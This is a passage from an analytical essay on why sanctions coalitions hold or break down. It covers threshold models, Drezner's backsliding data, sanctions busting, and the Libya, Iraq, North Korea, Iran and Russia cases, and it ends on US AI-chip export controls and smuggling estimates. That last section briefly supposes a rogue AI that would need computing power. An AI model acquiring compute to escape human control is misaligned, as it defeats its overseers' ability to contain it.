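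In the third row, the target induces the most loyal member to leave. That makes two departures, so both states with a threshold of 2 leave as well, and the rest follow. A target that can pay any member enough to leave therefore does not have to find the weakest one. The primary sender has a harder task, because it must guess which wavering government the others are watching.

The model counts every departure equally, although Argentina's mattered far more to the grain embargo than the departure of a country with no grain to sell would have. It assumes that governments know who has left, so it fits open defiance better than evasion. It also assumes that they react only to past departures, but they may act on what they expect others to do. Its greatest weakness as an explanation is that a researcher who knows the outcome can always choose thresholds that match it.

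### Drezner's test of smuggling and backsliding

When Drezner wrote, repeated statistical tests had found that cooperation among sanctioning states either made no difference to the success of sanctions or was associated with less success. This was puzzling because sanctions by many states ought to hurt more than sanctions by one. Drezner looked for an explanation in 110 sanctions episodes from a data set covering 1914 to 1990.

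Drezner found little sign that coalitions form mainly over disputes in which the target will not give way. Cooperation was not significantly more common in territorial disputes or against hostile states. He therefore considered two enforcement problems. Private companies might keep trading secretly, so that a large coalition hurt the target little more than a single sender would. Or governments might backslide, giving the target good reason to wait for the coalition to fall apart.

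Private sanctions-busting explained little. Without an international organization's backing, sanctions cost the target an average of 1.04 percent of its national output when the primary sender acted alone and 3.27 percent when it had significant cooperation. With both significant cooperation and an organization's backing, the average was only slightly higher, at 3.73 percent. Private busting may have reduced these losses, but it did not cancel out the effect of adding more senders.

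The results on concessions pointed to backsliding. Drezner scored cooperation from 1 (none) to 4 (significant) and estimated how it affected the size of the target's concessions. Leaving aside the other factors he controlled for, the estimate is:

index = −0.594 × cooperation − 1.396 × organization + 0.915 × cooperation × organization

"Organization" equals 1 if an international organization supported the sanctions and 0 otherwise. A higher index predicts larger concessions, but the index is not measured in points on Drezner's concessions scale. The index is −0.594 for acting alone. For full cooperation, it is −2.376 without an organization's support and −0.112 with it. The table shows the difference from acting alone at each level of cooperation.

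| Cooperation | Without an organization | With an organization |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 0 | −0.481 |
| Minor (2) | −0.594 | −0.160 |
| Modest (3) | −1.188 | +0.161 |
| Significant (4) | −1.782 | +0.482 |

Full cooperation did somewhat better than acting alone when an organization supported it, but considerably worse when none did. Minor cooperation did slightly worse than acting alone even with an organization's support.

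The estimate of −1.396 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the true value could be zero or even positive. Changing it by one standard error in either direction, with the other coefficients held fixed, changes the +0.482 to −0.72 or +1.68. The coefficients for cooperation and for cooperation combined with an organization are both statistically significant. The evidence that voluntary coalitions did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that organized coalitions did better than a single sender.

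The comparison also holds the target's losses constant, although larger coalitions caused larger losses, which made concessions more likely. Each percentage point of national output lost added 0.206 to the index. Including the effect of the average extra losses from full cooperation changes the −1.782 to about −1.3 and the +0.482 to about +1.0. This rough adjustment suggests that the first comparison understates the effectiveness of both kinds of coalition.

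Drezner inferred backsliding from the pattern of concessions rather than observing members leave, and governments might have conceded little to voluntary coalitions for other reasons. His cooperation score measures what states initially committed to do, so the grain embargo counts as relatively high cooperation even though it collapsed. International organizations supported the primary sender in only 24 of the relevant episodes.

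He explains the difference by arguing that an international organization gives members reasons to stay. It can pass payments to wavering states, as the sanctions coalition against Iraq did for Jordan and Turkey. Regular meetings reassure governments that the others are still taking part. Leaders can also tell domestic critics that leaving would damage the organization, which many governments value for other reasons. Japan, for example, hesitated to sanction North Korea in 1993–94 without UN support, partly because Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Korean residents.

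Drezner also quotes a Yugoslav official who said, about ten weeks into NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, that the government had convinced itself the alliance would have split weeks earlier. This example involves a war rather than sanctions, and Yugoslavia guessed wrong, but it shows that a target may hold out in the hope that a coalition will break up.

Later data cast doubt on Drezner's broad claim that voluntary cooperation is worse than none, but an organization's involvement still seems to matter. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan 2009) used a newer data set and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. The advantage depended on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an international institution was involved. In Walentek's sample from an updated version of that data set, which includes threats as well as imposed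 sanctions, 56 percent of multilateral efforts succeeded, compared with 35 percent of unilateral ones.

### Trade for profit and aid for politics

States outside a coalition can also weaken it. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), the political scientist Bryan Early examined nearly 100 cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002. When even one outside state sharply increased its trade with the target, the sanctions were 30 percent less likely to succeed that year, and the United States was 7 percent more likely to give up. If these are relative changes, as the wording suggests, a 10 percent chance of success would fall to 7 percent.

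Early distinguishes sanctions busters that trade with the target for profit from those that give it aid. Companies in the target country find it cheaper to replace lost business through a few convenient places than to look for partners all over the world, and foreign companies move to the same places to serve them. Iran relied on the United Arab Emirates in this way for decades. The government of such a country need not sympathize with the target, and it becomes less likely to join the sanctions as its merchants earn more from the trade.

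Aid costs the donor money, so the motive for giving it is usually political. The Soviet Union gave Cuba large amounts of aid during the Cold War, and Venezuela did the same after Hugo Chávez became president. Aid can protect a government from sanctions more directly than trade can, because the government's leaders can spend it on their supporters. But relying on aid also leaves them vulnerable if the donor changes its mind or runs out of money.

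Bryan Early estimated that an increase of about $230 million in a target's foreign aid made American sanctions 9 percent less likely to succeed in a given year and 41 percent more likely to end in failure. The aid figure covers all official development aid, much of which donors may have given for reasons unrelated to the sanctions. Support for a target can combine commercial and political motives. In Pakistan, traders profited from business with the Taliban, while the army wanted a friendly government in Kabul.

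Some of the most active sanctions busters were friends of the United States. Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France all traded with Cuba despite the American embargo. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (Early 2009), a study of 77 cases from 1950 to 1990, found that a sanctioning state's close allies were more likely than other states to bust its sanctions, and that commercial motives explained sanctions busting better than power politics did. *Busted Sanctions* (Early 2015) presents third-party support as the main reason sanctions achieve their goals less than a third of the time.

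Early argues that an alliance protects an ally from punishment. The United States does not want to endanger its defense agreements over an ally's trade with Cuba, so an ally that would lose a lot of business by joining the sanctions can refuse fairly safely. Companies notice this and move their trade to that country.

Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, challenges the evidence for this pattern. Canada's trade with Cuba counts as sanctions busting only if it exceeded what the two countries would normally have traded. Canada's defense pact with the United States also predated the embargo. Golub therefore compared trade in years with and without sanctions for 71 targets and 199 other states from 1950 to 2006. The model controlled for the size of each economy and lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance.

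Several earlier findings did not hold. The target's own allies did not increase their trade with it to offset the sanctions, and during the Cold War they traded less with it than usual once sanctions began. Trade did not shift especially toward the countries that depended most on the target. American allies were not especially likely to bust sanctions between 1950 and 1991, which contradicts Early's result for almost the same years.

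The pattern changed after the Cold War. For a country that did 1 percent of its trade with the target, a defense pact with the United States was associated with 24 percent more trade with the target in years without sanctions and 42 percent more in years with them between 1992 and 2006. Golub suggests that American allies felt less need to follow Washington once the Soviet threat had gone. But in an alternative version of the model, the effect held only for exports to the target, not for total trade.

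Golub tested which states bust sanctions, but not how much they reduce the sanctions' chance of success. Early's estimate of the damage one sanctions buster can do may therefore still be right, even if the account of why allies bust sanctions applies only to recent decades.

### From American sanctions to UN mandates

Most of this evidence comes from sanctions led by the United States. Early and Golub studied only American sanctions, and the United States led more than half of the episodes in Drezner's data. Canada had never agreed to stop trading with Cuba, so its trade weakened the embargo without counting as backsliding. Under UN sanctions, a government that trades in forbidden goods breaks the law, which should make it more reluctant to do so openly.

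But the Council also binds governments that never wanted the sanctions, so a UN coalition may have more members with low thresholds for leaving than a voluntary one, whose members all chose to join or gave in to pressure. Golub cites work by Early and Robert Spice showing that larger organizations are ineffective at keeping their members from busting sanctions, and nearly every state belongs to the UN. Drezner's measure of an organization's support counts any body that called for sanctions, so it does not isolate the effect of a binding UN order.

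Another problem, which Early and Cilizoglu (2020) note in *Economic Sanctions in Flux*, is that most knowledge of sanctions rests on cases from the twentieth century, when governments relied more on broad trade restrictions. Since the early 2000s, governments have more often targeted individuals, companies and financial transactions. Early and Cilizoglu expect many older findings to hold but want researchers to retest them. This is a smaller concern for Libya, because the sanctions against it date from the 1990s.

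Libya is a difficult case for Drezner's argument that an organization's backing prevents backsliding. The Security Council had ordered the flight ban, but African governments defied it. Some of the benefits Drezner expects from an organization were weak or missing. The UN Charter gave states that lost money only a right to consult the Council, and few governments reported on what they had done, so members had little assurance that others were complying.

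African leaders also belonged to a second organization, the OAU. It set a common date for its members to stop complying with the ban, which gave potential defectors the reassurance that Drezner expects an organization to give loyal members. Each government could expect others to break the ban too, and could describe defiance as loyalty to Africa. Drezner's model does not include a rival organization that helps members leave.

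Profit explains little about which states defied the flight ban. The European countries that bought Libyan oil had the most trade at stake, but they could keep buying it legally. The African presidents who flew to Tripoli brought Libya little trade. Libya's payment of Gambia's UN arrears somewhat resembles the Soviet offer to Argentina, since in each case the target gave a coalition member something of value. But that payment can explain only one of the flights.

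The evidence fits the contagion argument somewhat better. Reported violations by African governments rose from three in July 1998 to six in early September, but Chad and Niger had already flown in July, so only four of the six governments were new. All of them faced the same OAU deadline and had the same Libyan anniversary to attend, so they may have been following a shared timetable more than each other's example. Most Arab governments kept observing the ban after the African flights. In Granovetter's model, they may have had higher thresholds, but there is no independent way to check those thresholds.

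Libya eventually handed over the two suspects, which fits Drezner's finding that organized coalitions win larger concessions. His explanation fits the case less well. He expected members to stay partly because leaving would damage an organization they valued. If Hurd's account is right, the fear of damaging the Security Council affected the two main senders most, and they offered Libya better terms to protect the Council.

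## How long coalitions last and what prolongs them

The sanctions on Libya lasted three, six, seven or eleven years, depending on which event one treats as their end. Governments applied the flight ban fairly well for about three years after April 1992, until Libya began unauthorized pilgrim flights. The Arab League approved partial non-compliance after nearly five and a half years, and the OAU threatened a general refusal to comply after a little more than six. The Security Council suspended the sanctions in April 1999, after seven years, and formally ended them in 2003.

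The available statistics record how long sanctions were officially in force. That period has exact dates and ends when the body that imposed the sanctions lifts them or lets them lapse. How long most members apply the sanctions matters more to the target, but that period has no exact end because enforcement fades gradually.

### What the statistics on duration measure

The episodes in Drezner's data began between 1914 and 1990 and lasted about five years on average. The most common length was under a year, and 70 percent lasted less than five years, but a minority of very long episodes raises the average. Drezner followed the cases only to 1995, so his data understate how long some of them lasted, such as the American embargo on Cuba, which began in the early 1960s and continued long after the data end.

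This pattern is close to what a constant risk of ending would produce. If every episode had the same chance of ending in any year, and the average length was five years, about 63 percent would end within five years. Drezner's statistical model allows the risk to rise or fall as sanctions age, and the estimated risk is almost flat. Sanctions fatigue would make the risk rise, but the estimate can hide growing fatigue within each effort because fragile efforts end early and leave the sturdier ones.

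Of the seven factors in the model, only how friendly the sender and target had been beforehand clearly affected duration. Episodes were about 41 percent shorter for each step from hostile to cordial on a three-point scale. Episodes with support from an international organization were about 60 percent longer, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a third shorter to almost four times as long. The extent of cooperation made practically no difference.

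These figures do not measure how strong a coalition is. Of the 110 observations for which Drezner compared levels of cooperation, 61 involved none and only ten involved significant cooperation, so the five-year average mostly describes states acting alone. An episode can be short because the coalition won within months or because it collapsed. The grain embargo against the Soviet Union, for example, failed after about fifteen months. An episode can be long because the target holds out for decades against a united coalition, or because sanctions remain formally in force after many members have stopped applying them.

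The time until a member first openly defies the sanctions is a better guide, though it doesn't capture evasion that governments quietly tolerate. The Libya coalition can be roughly compared with four others, none of which formed over harboring. They sanctioned Iraq for invading Kuwait, North Korea and Iran for their nuclear programs, and Russia for invading Ukraine. Giving up a war or a weapons program is usually a bigger sacrifice for a government than surrendering a suspect, so these targets may have had stronger reasons to hold out.

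| Target | Start of sanctions | First open break | Time to that break | Outcome or position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | April 1992 | Arab League's partial refusal, September 1997 | 5 years 5 months | Suspended in 1999, ended in 2003 |
| Iraq (flight ban) | September 1990 | French flight, September 2000 | 10 years | Overtaken by the invasion of 2003 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | No clear refusal; Russia vetoed UN monitoring in March 2024 | 17 years 5 months to the veto | In force, with widespread evasion |
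| Iran (restored sanctions) | September 2025 | Russia and China rejected them from the start | None | In force, without UN experts |
| Russia (EU sanctions) | Greatly widened from February 2022 | No withdrawal; vetoes delayed a renewal in September 2026 | Not reached | Listings extended to September 2029 |

### The flights into Baghdad

Iraq's flight ban most resembles Libya's. Throughout the 1990s, the sanctions committee and UN members took resolution 670 of 1990 to mean that every civilian flight to Iraq needed the committee's approval. NNBW's *Iraq reopens airport closed since Gulf War* slightly overstated compliance when it described the ban as "disputed but invariably observed". Al Bawaba's *Russian Jet Defies UN Sanctions to Land at Baghdad Airport* (2000) reported that Iraqi planes had broken the embargo in 1999 to carry pilgrims to Mecca, and that an Italian pilot had landed without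 authorization in April 2000. But no government had yet openly defied the committee by sending a plane. When Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, visited Iraq in August 2000, he crossed the border from Iran by car, much as Nelson Mandela had driven to Tripoli.

Baghdad's airport reopened that month. On 22 September a British official reported that a French civilian aircraft had flown there from Paris without the committee's approval. According to *Development of UK strategy and options, September 2000 to September 2001*, a chapter of the official British inquiry into the Iraq war, France notified the committee in advance, said it was not asking permission, and ignored the chairman's request to delay the flight. France and Russia argued that the resolutions did not restrict flights without cargo, but they accepted that a separate resolution ruled out the payments needed for commercial service.

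Iraq immediately tried to turn these flights into a precedent. Its vice president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, publicly regretted that the first plane to arrive had not been Arab, and a Jordanian newspaper asked, "Where are the Arab planes?", according to Al Bawaba's *Russia Keeps Up Flow of Flights to Iraq Despite US Anger*. A Jordanian plane landed on 27 September, but with UN approval. SpaceDaily credits the Russian and French flights with spurring Arab states to defy the embargo. Jack Straw, who became British foreign secretary in 2001, told the inquiry that the UN's failure to censure the French flight led to the "total collapse" of the travel ban.

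A British briefing from February 2001, by contrast, counted more than 150 humanitarian flights since the airport had reopened and noted that the committee had approved all but a handful in advance. Iraq had presented the approved flights as violations, as Libya had done with the Egyptian president's visit. Both accounts can be right, because most governments still asked permission, but the committee granted it so often that the ban no longer isolated Baghdad.

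That same month, Iraqi Airways flew a Boeing 747 to Damascus with seven passengers and announced a twice-weekly service. The journalist Gerald Butt called this a clear breach. Syria tolerated it, but Butt noted that Syrian officials were distancing themselves from the idea of regular flights.

The ban held for ten years, then weakened badly within five months of the first open refusal. That refusal may have led other governments to follow, but the airport's reopening could also explain the change. The airport had been closed for most of the decade, so governments had had little opportunity to test the ban. When it reopened, all of them could do so at once, and they might have flown even without the French example.

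### North Korea after the UN panel

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The veto was lawful and left every sanction in place, along with the Security Council's sanctions committee. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) reproduces a notice that the committee amended its sanctions list on 13 November 2026.

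Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). Its work shows that the legal rules are a poor guide to whether states comply. In 2017 the Security Council barred states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and required them to send existing workers home by 2019. The team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working in at least 17 countries and earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

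China hosted most of the North Korean workers abroad, an estimated 20,000 to 70,000. Russia had 15,000 to 30,000 at the end of 2025, some of them making military drones. At the report's average of $7,500 a year each, the workers in Russia would earn about $112 million to $225 million, most of which Pyongyang confiscates. The monitoring team says the Russian government created a student visa scheme to disguise the workers. It would not need to disguise them if it had openly renounced the sanctions, so it apparently still sees some disadvantage in admitting a breach.

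North Korea's banned coal exports have also recovered, according to a human rights group in Seoul and a British research group that traced the shipping network through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The loss of the UN panel may have helped, but it cannot be the only cause. Many countries had already missed the deadline for sending North Korean workers home more than four years before the veto, and the war in Ukraine has given Russia new reasons to deal with North Korea.

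The remaining coalition is still active. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union (EU) issued a joint statement backing continued enforcement, which North Korea called a "strategic failure" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). But losing two permanent members of the Security Council matters far more than their number suggests, because both are North Korea's neighbors and provide most of the work and much of the transport that the sanctions were meant to cut off.

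### Iran and Russia

The UN sanctions restored on Iran in 2025 never had general acceptance. The Security Council had lifted earlier sanctions under a 2015 nuclear deal, which included a "snapback" mechanism for restoring them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. Russia says the snapback was illegal. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia also argues that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, leaving the Council no basis for further action. The expiry argument is weak unless the snapback was invalid, because the three governments had completed it three weeks before that date.

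The dispute has prevented any UN monitoring. The snapback revived a sanctions committee and authorized an expert panel, but the Council never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported on 10 September that the two governments were also resisting efforts to get the committee working. A week later they vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate by a year, in a vote of eleven to two with Somalia and Pakistan abstaining (Newsday, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The asset freeze, arms embargo and missile restrictions remain in force, at least for governments that accept the snapback. France has said it will study how to enforce them, and one option is a monitoring team like the one for North Korea. A war in Iran that began earlier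 in 2026 makes it hard to tell how much harm the sanctions alone are doing.

The coalition against Russia is voluntary, because Russia can veto UN sanctions on itself. The coalition's 27 EU members are the easiest to observe, since they have had to renew their sanctions regularly by unanimous vote. In June 2026, for the first time, they renewed sanctions for twelve months instead of six. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) attributed the agreement to a change of government in Hungary, but Bulgaria was already blocking the next package.

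The EU renews its list of sanctioned people and companies separately. In September, France and Slovakia vetoed the renewal, and ambassadors could agree to extend the list by only one week, according to Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026). The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) gave the new deadline as 22 September. On that day, the members agreed to remove two businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, and to extend the other listings for three years. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) reported that France and Luxembourg had asked for the removals, Latvia had strongly opposed them, and Belgium had abstained.

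The dispute over renewals has not stopped the EU from expanding its sanctions. In October it adopted its largest package so far, covering 1,569 individuals and entities, mainly in Russia's military industry (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). In November, *EU readies fresh sanctions on Russia to counter 'absurd' demands* (Euronews, 2026) named banks, cryptocurrency platforms and the "shadow fleet" of tankers as the most likely targets of another round. *EU establishes new sanctions office targeting Russia, North Korea* (Sokolin, 2026) described a new EU office to handle sanctions from design to enforcement. Longer sanctions lists do not prove, however, that companies are complying better.

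### How sanctions end

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution to end sanctions or one to renew them. Whether sanctions continue during a deadlock therefore depends on the terms of the original resolution.

| Rule | Result of a deadlock | Who gains bargaining power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | Sanctions continue | Permanent members that favor them | Libya from 1992 |
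| Fixed term | Sanctions lapse | Permanent members that oppose them, and the target | The wider Taliban sanctions of resolution 1333 |
| Suspension after a set event | Sanctions stop once the event happens | A target willing to comply | Libya under resolution 1192 |
| Snapback | Lifted sanctions return | Permanent members that want them back | Iran in 2025 |

Because the Libyan sanctions were open-ended, the United States or Britain could keep them in force alone, even if every other member of the Council wanted them lifted. Lawyers call this a "reverse veto". The Council reviewed the sanctions several times a year, but a review changed nothing unless the sponsors agreed. African governments could complain, ask the sponsors for better terms, or disobey. The reverse veto kept members legally bound, but it probably made the coalition break down sooner, because discontented members had no lawful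 way to end their obligations.

When sanctions have a fixed term, their sponsors must win support for them again each time the term ends. Resolution 1333 set its main measures for twelve months from January 2001, after which the Council would decide whether to extend them. Both governments and the Taliban could look forward to that date. China had abstained in the first vote and could have vetoed an extension. The Taliban would still have faced the narrower sanctions of 1999, which had no end date, so waiting could have brought them only partial relief. The war began before the twelve months were up, so it is unknown whether the coalition would have survived a renewal vote.

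In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's Mali sanctions, and all of them lapsed. With North Korea and Iran, Russia could end or prevent only the monitoring, because the experts' mandates had expiry dates and the sanctions did not. Sponsors who want durable sanctions might therefore give the experts the same term as the measures, so that the monitoring can't be vetoed separately. Opponents might then refuse to pass the sanctions at all.

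The EU's experience gives a rough idea of what a coalition may concede to avoid frequent renewal votes. Two governments got two prominent men removed from the sanctions list, and in return the coalition extended the sanctions for three years instead of six months. This one agreement replaced six renewal votes, at each of which any of the 27 members could have vetoed an extension. The new term runs to 22 September 2029 (The Insider, *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years*, 2026). Russia now has less to gain by waiting for the next vote, but a member that changes its mind before then will find it harder to leave lawfully, as African governments did.

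Suspending sanctions after a set event avoids some of these problems, and it suits harboring cases because officials can easily verify that a suspect has arrived in court. It works less well for demands such as ending support for terrorism, where those imposing the sanctions can always dispute whether the target has complied.

### Compensation for neighbors

A state that borders the target often loses the most trade and has the best opportunities for smuggling, so compensating it can be worthwhile. Drezner mentions payments to Jordan, Turkey and other frontier states in the campaign against Iraq, and notes that the George H. W. Bush administration forgave large debts to win and enforce support for the sanctions.

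Jordan's later behavior suggests that such payments have some value but also limits. *Saddam and the Economic Lever* (Schenker, 2000) describes Jordan as an important American ally that was already receiving substantial aid when its plane flew to Baghdad. The aid did not prevent the flight, but it may have helped persuade Jordan to seek the UN committee's approval first, although Jordan could have had other reasons for doing so. Iraq was also offering economic rewards to governments that opposed its isolation, so the sponsors were competing with Iraq for the support of the same neighbors.

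That competition favors the target. Suppose four exporters could each have sold the Soviet Union $100 million of grain at the market price during the grain embargo. The Soviet Union would have had to spend an extra $25 million to win over one of them at the 25 percent premium it offered Argentina. The United States would have had to offer $25 million to each of the four, or $100 million in all, unless it knew which one would waver. Compensation is therefore cheapest when the target has only one or two routes to the outside world. It also does little to persuade a government that opposes the sanctions on principle.

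### Inspectors at the border

The sanctions on Yugoslavia were a serious test of field monitoring. In May 1992 the Security Council imposed a general trade ban because of Serbia's role in the Balkan wars. Within six months the Council admitted that the ban was not working. The sanctioning states then stationed customs inspectors in Macedonia, set up a maritime exclusion zone and froze Serbian assets.

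Drezner concludes that these steps tightened the sanctions but did not stop oil and other strategic goods. According to one report he cites, more than a thousand loaded trucks passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Even Albania, which had poor relations with Serbia, could not prevent much of the cross-border traffic. This is a poor result for an effort far larger than anything the UN placed around Afghanistan. But inspectors can still help by making smuggling slower and more expensive.

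Monitoring can also help a government keep control at home. Large-scale smuggling enriches people outside the state's control, and Drezner argues that this creates pressure to legalize the trade by lifting the sanctions. Weak states may accept inspectors from an international organization even if they would refuse them from a single powerful country. Monitoring still requires the host's consent and cooperation. Inspectors could help Macedonia, whose government lacked the capacity to police its border, but they could not have made Pakistan's army stop sending supplies it wanted to send.

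MSMT, the replacement team for North Korea, collects information from its member governments and public sources. Before its report appeared, it told 35 countries what it had found about them, which gave cooperative governments time to investigate or send workers home. The team does not need a Security Council vote, so Russia cannot veto its work. But Russia and China have no part in its findings and can dismiss it as a group of their opponents.

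### Humanitarian exemptions and narrower demands

An exemption can make a likely violation legal. After Iraq flew pilgrims to Mecca without permission in 1999, the UN soon authorized such flights, according to Al Bawaba. Saudi Arabia no longer had to choose between obeying the Security Council and accepting the pilgrims, and other governments no longer saw the rule broken in public every year.

Exemptions cost the senders little money, but they weaken the measure. The committee approved so many flights to Baghdad after August 2000 that permission became almost routine. The UN granted an exemption only after a violation, which may have taught Iraq that breaking the ban was a good way to get one. Exemptions work best when the committee decides early what it will allow and checks how travelers use the permission. This would not have satisfied France, which objected to needing the committee's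 approval at all.

Sponsors can also ask the target for less. A demand based on a widely shared principle attracts members but can make compromise difficult. According to Drezner, Iraq offered in late 1990 to leave all of Kuwait except two strategic islands. The coalition had formed to defend Kuwait's sovereignty, so accepting would have undermined the reason many governments had joined. South Africa's white government began making concessions in 1989, but most sanctions stayed until it had dismantled apartheid completely.

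These examples do not establish that demands based on principle usually prolong sanctions. Drezner found no significant link between claims of violated sovereignty and longer episodes. The coalition against South Africa also refused to compromise and eventually got what it wanted.

In harboring cases, the main demand is often already narrow. The sponsors can still change the venue, the charges or the guarantees they offer, as the United States and Britain did for Libya in August 1998. This can remove a reason wavering members give for leaving, but it also shows the target that holding out brings better terms. Sponsors lose least when they concede on procedure and keep the central demand. The Taliban's refusal of a reported offer of a large payment for Osama bin Laden suggests that some harboring states would reject even generous terms.

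### Secondary sanctions

Secondary sanctions penalize states, companies or banks in third countries for dealing with the target. They make foreign businesses choose between the target's market and the sender's. Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from business with the target and would lose $200 million if the United States cut it off from the dollar. The bank does better to stop once the chance of detection exceeds 2.5 percent, so enforcement does not have to be very good to deter a large international bank.

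In 1996 the United States passed one law penalizing foreign companies that invested in Cuba and another penalizing those that invested in Iran or Libya. The European Union and Japan protested against the second law, but Drezner judges that it helped deny Iran any appreciable foreign capital. The law did not achieve its larger purpose of changing Iran's foreign policy.

Such threats do not always work. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan threatened a trade war to make NATO allies join sanctions on the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland. The allies resisted, and he lifted the disputed measures that November. Threats also do little to deter a company with no business in the sender's market. The EU's October 2026 package penalized Russian entities for allegedly helping North Korea's weapons programs, but many firms in Russia's military industry probably had few European sales left to lose. Iran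 has turned to digital currency networks, which rely less on the large banks that secondary sanctions deter most. Newsday reported that in September 2026 the United States penalized two companies it accused of running such networks.

The main objection to secondary sanctions is that they force compliance but weaken governments' support for the sanctions. A government may see the penalties as an attack on its right to set its own trade policy, even if it agrees with the sanctions' purpose. Its companies obey, but its diplomats have less reason to defend the sanctions and more reason to look for ways to trade without the dollar. If the primary sender later relaxes the penalties, members that stayed only out of fear have no reason to remain. The target can also argue, as Libya did, that one or two powerful states are imposing their will on everyone else.

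Defenders of secondary sanctions can reply that many coalitions never depended much on consent. If Lisa Martin is right that states often join because the leader has pressured them, secondary sanctions only make that pressure more explicit. They also reassure companies that leave the target's market, since rivals that take their business risk a penalty. And a government can protest loudly while its banks comply, as happened in Europe and Japan after 1996. This can satisfy critics at home without weakening the sanctions much.

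The reply is persuasive for trade and finance, where businesses make most of the decisions, but weaker for measures that depend on governments. The 1996 American law threatened foreign companies that invested in Libyan oil, but it gave African presidents no reason to stay away from Tripoli in 1998. Keeping them in the coalition would have required their consent or a threat aimed at their governments.

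## What controls on AI chips show

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and pressed other governments to help. These controls are the closest existing test of whether states can deny a country computing power, which a rogue AI would also need. They require a license for certain sales instead of banning all dealings, but for most of that time American officials refused licenses by default. Like sanctions, the controls depend on the cooperation of third countries that profit from the trade.

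### Few makers, many resellers

A few companies control the early stages of production. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large AI models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuits onto silicon, and on other equipment from Japan and the United States. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the specialized memory.

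American law applies directly to most of this chain. Under the foreign direct product rule, US regulators claim authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the buyer is. The United States therefore needs less voluntary help from Taiwan than it needed from Canada and Australia during the grain embargo against the Soviet Union.

Chips are much harder to control once they leave the factory. Server makers, distributors and cloud companies resell them or rent them out in dozens of countries. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). In 2024, reporters found 70 to 100 sellers offering restricted chips in China, where the law does not forbid the sales.

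China also makes its own AI chips, though far fewer than it wants. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, produces 200,000 a year. It compares this with estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for a single Nvidia model, the H20. Both figures are from around 2025, and Huawei's output may have grown since.

### How many chips reached China

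In a 2023 study, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. That forecast was too low. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and concluded that smuggling had probably become large enough to significantly undermine the controls.

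The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, measured smuggling in H100-equivalents, one of which is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. It approached the total from two directions:

1. For diversion, it added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for claims that might be false or overstated, then scaled up the result for cases that nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000.
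2. For resale, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled, and allowed for chips that bypassed these sellers. The median was about 700,000.
3. It combined the two in a simulation that drew each uncertain number at random many times. The result was 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| Estimate (90 percent range) | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total for both years in H100-equivalents |
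|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | Taken from CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used part of the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

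The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion reached China. The total smuggled would be 1.3 million if investigators had found 10 percent of it, 520,000 if they had found 25 percent, and about 160,000 if they had found 80 percent. Epoch considered detection rates across this whole range and centered them on 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The analogy is reasonable, but detection rates for those crimes are not evidence of the rate for chip smuggling.

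Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. At the top of the range, China would have smuggled more computing power than it had bought legally or made itself.

### Prosecutions and missing stock

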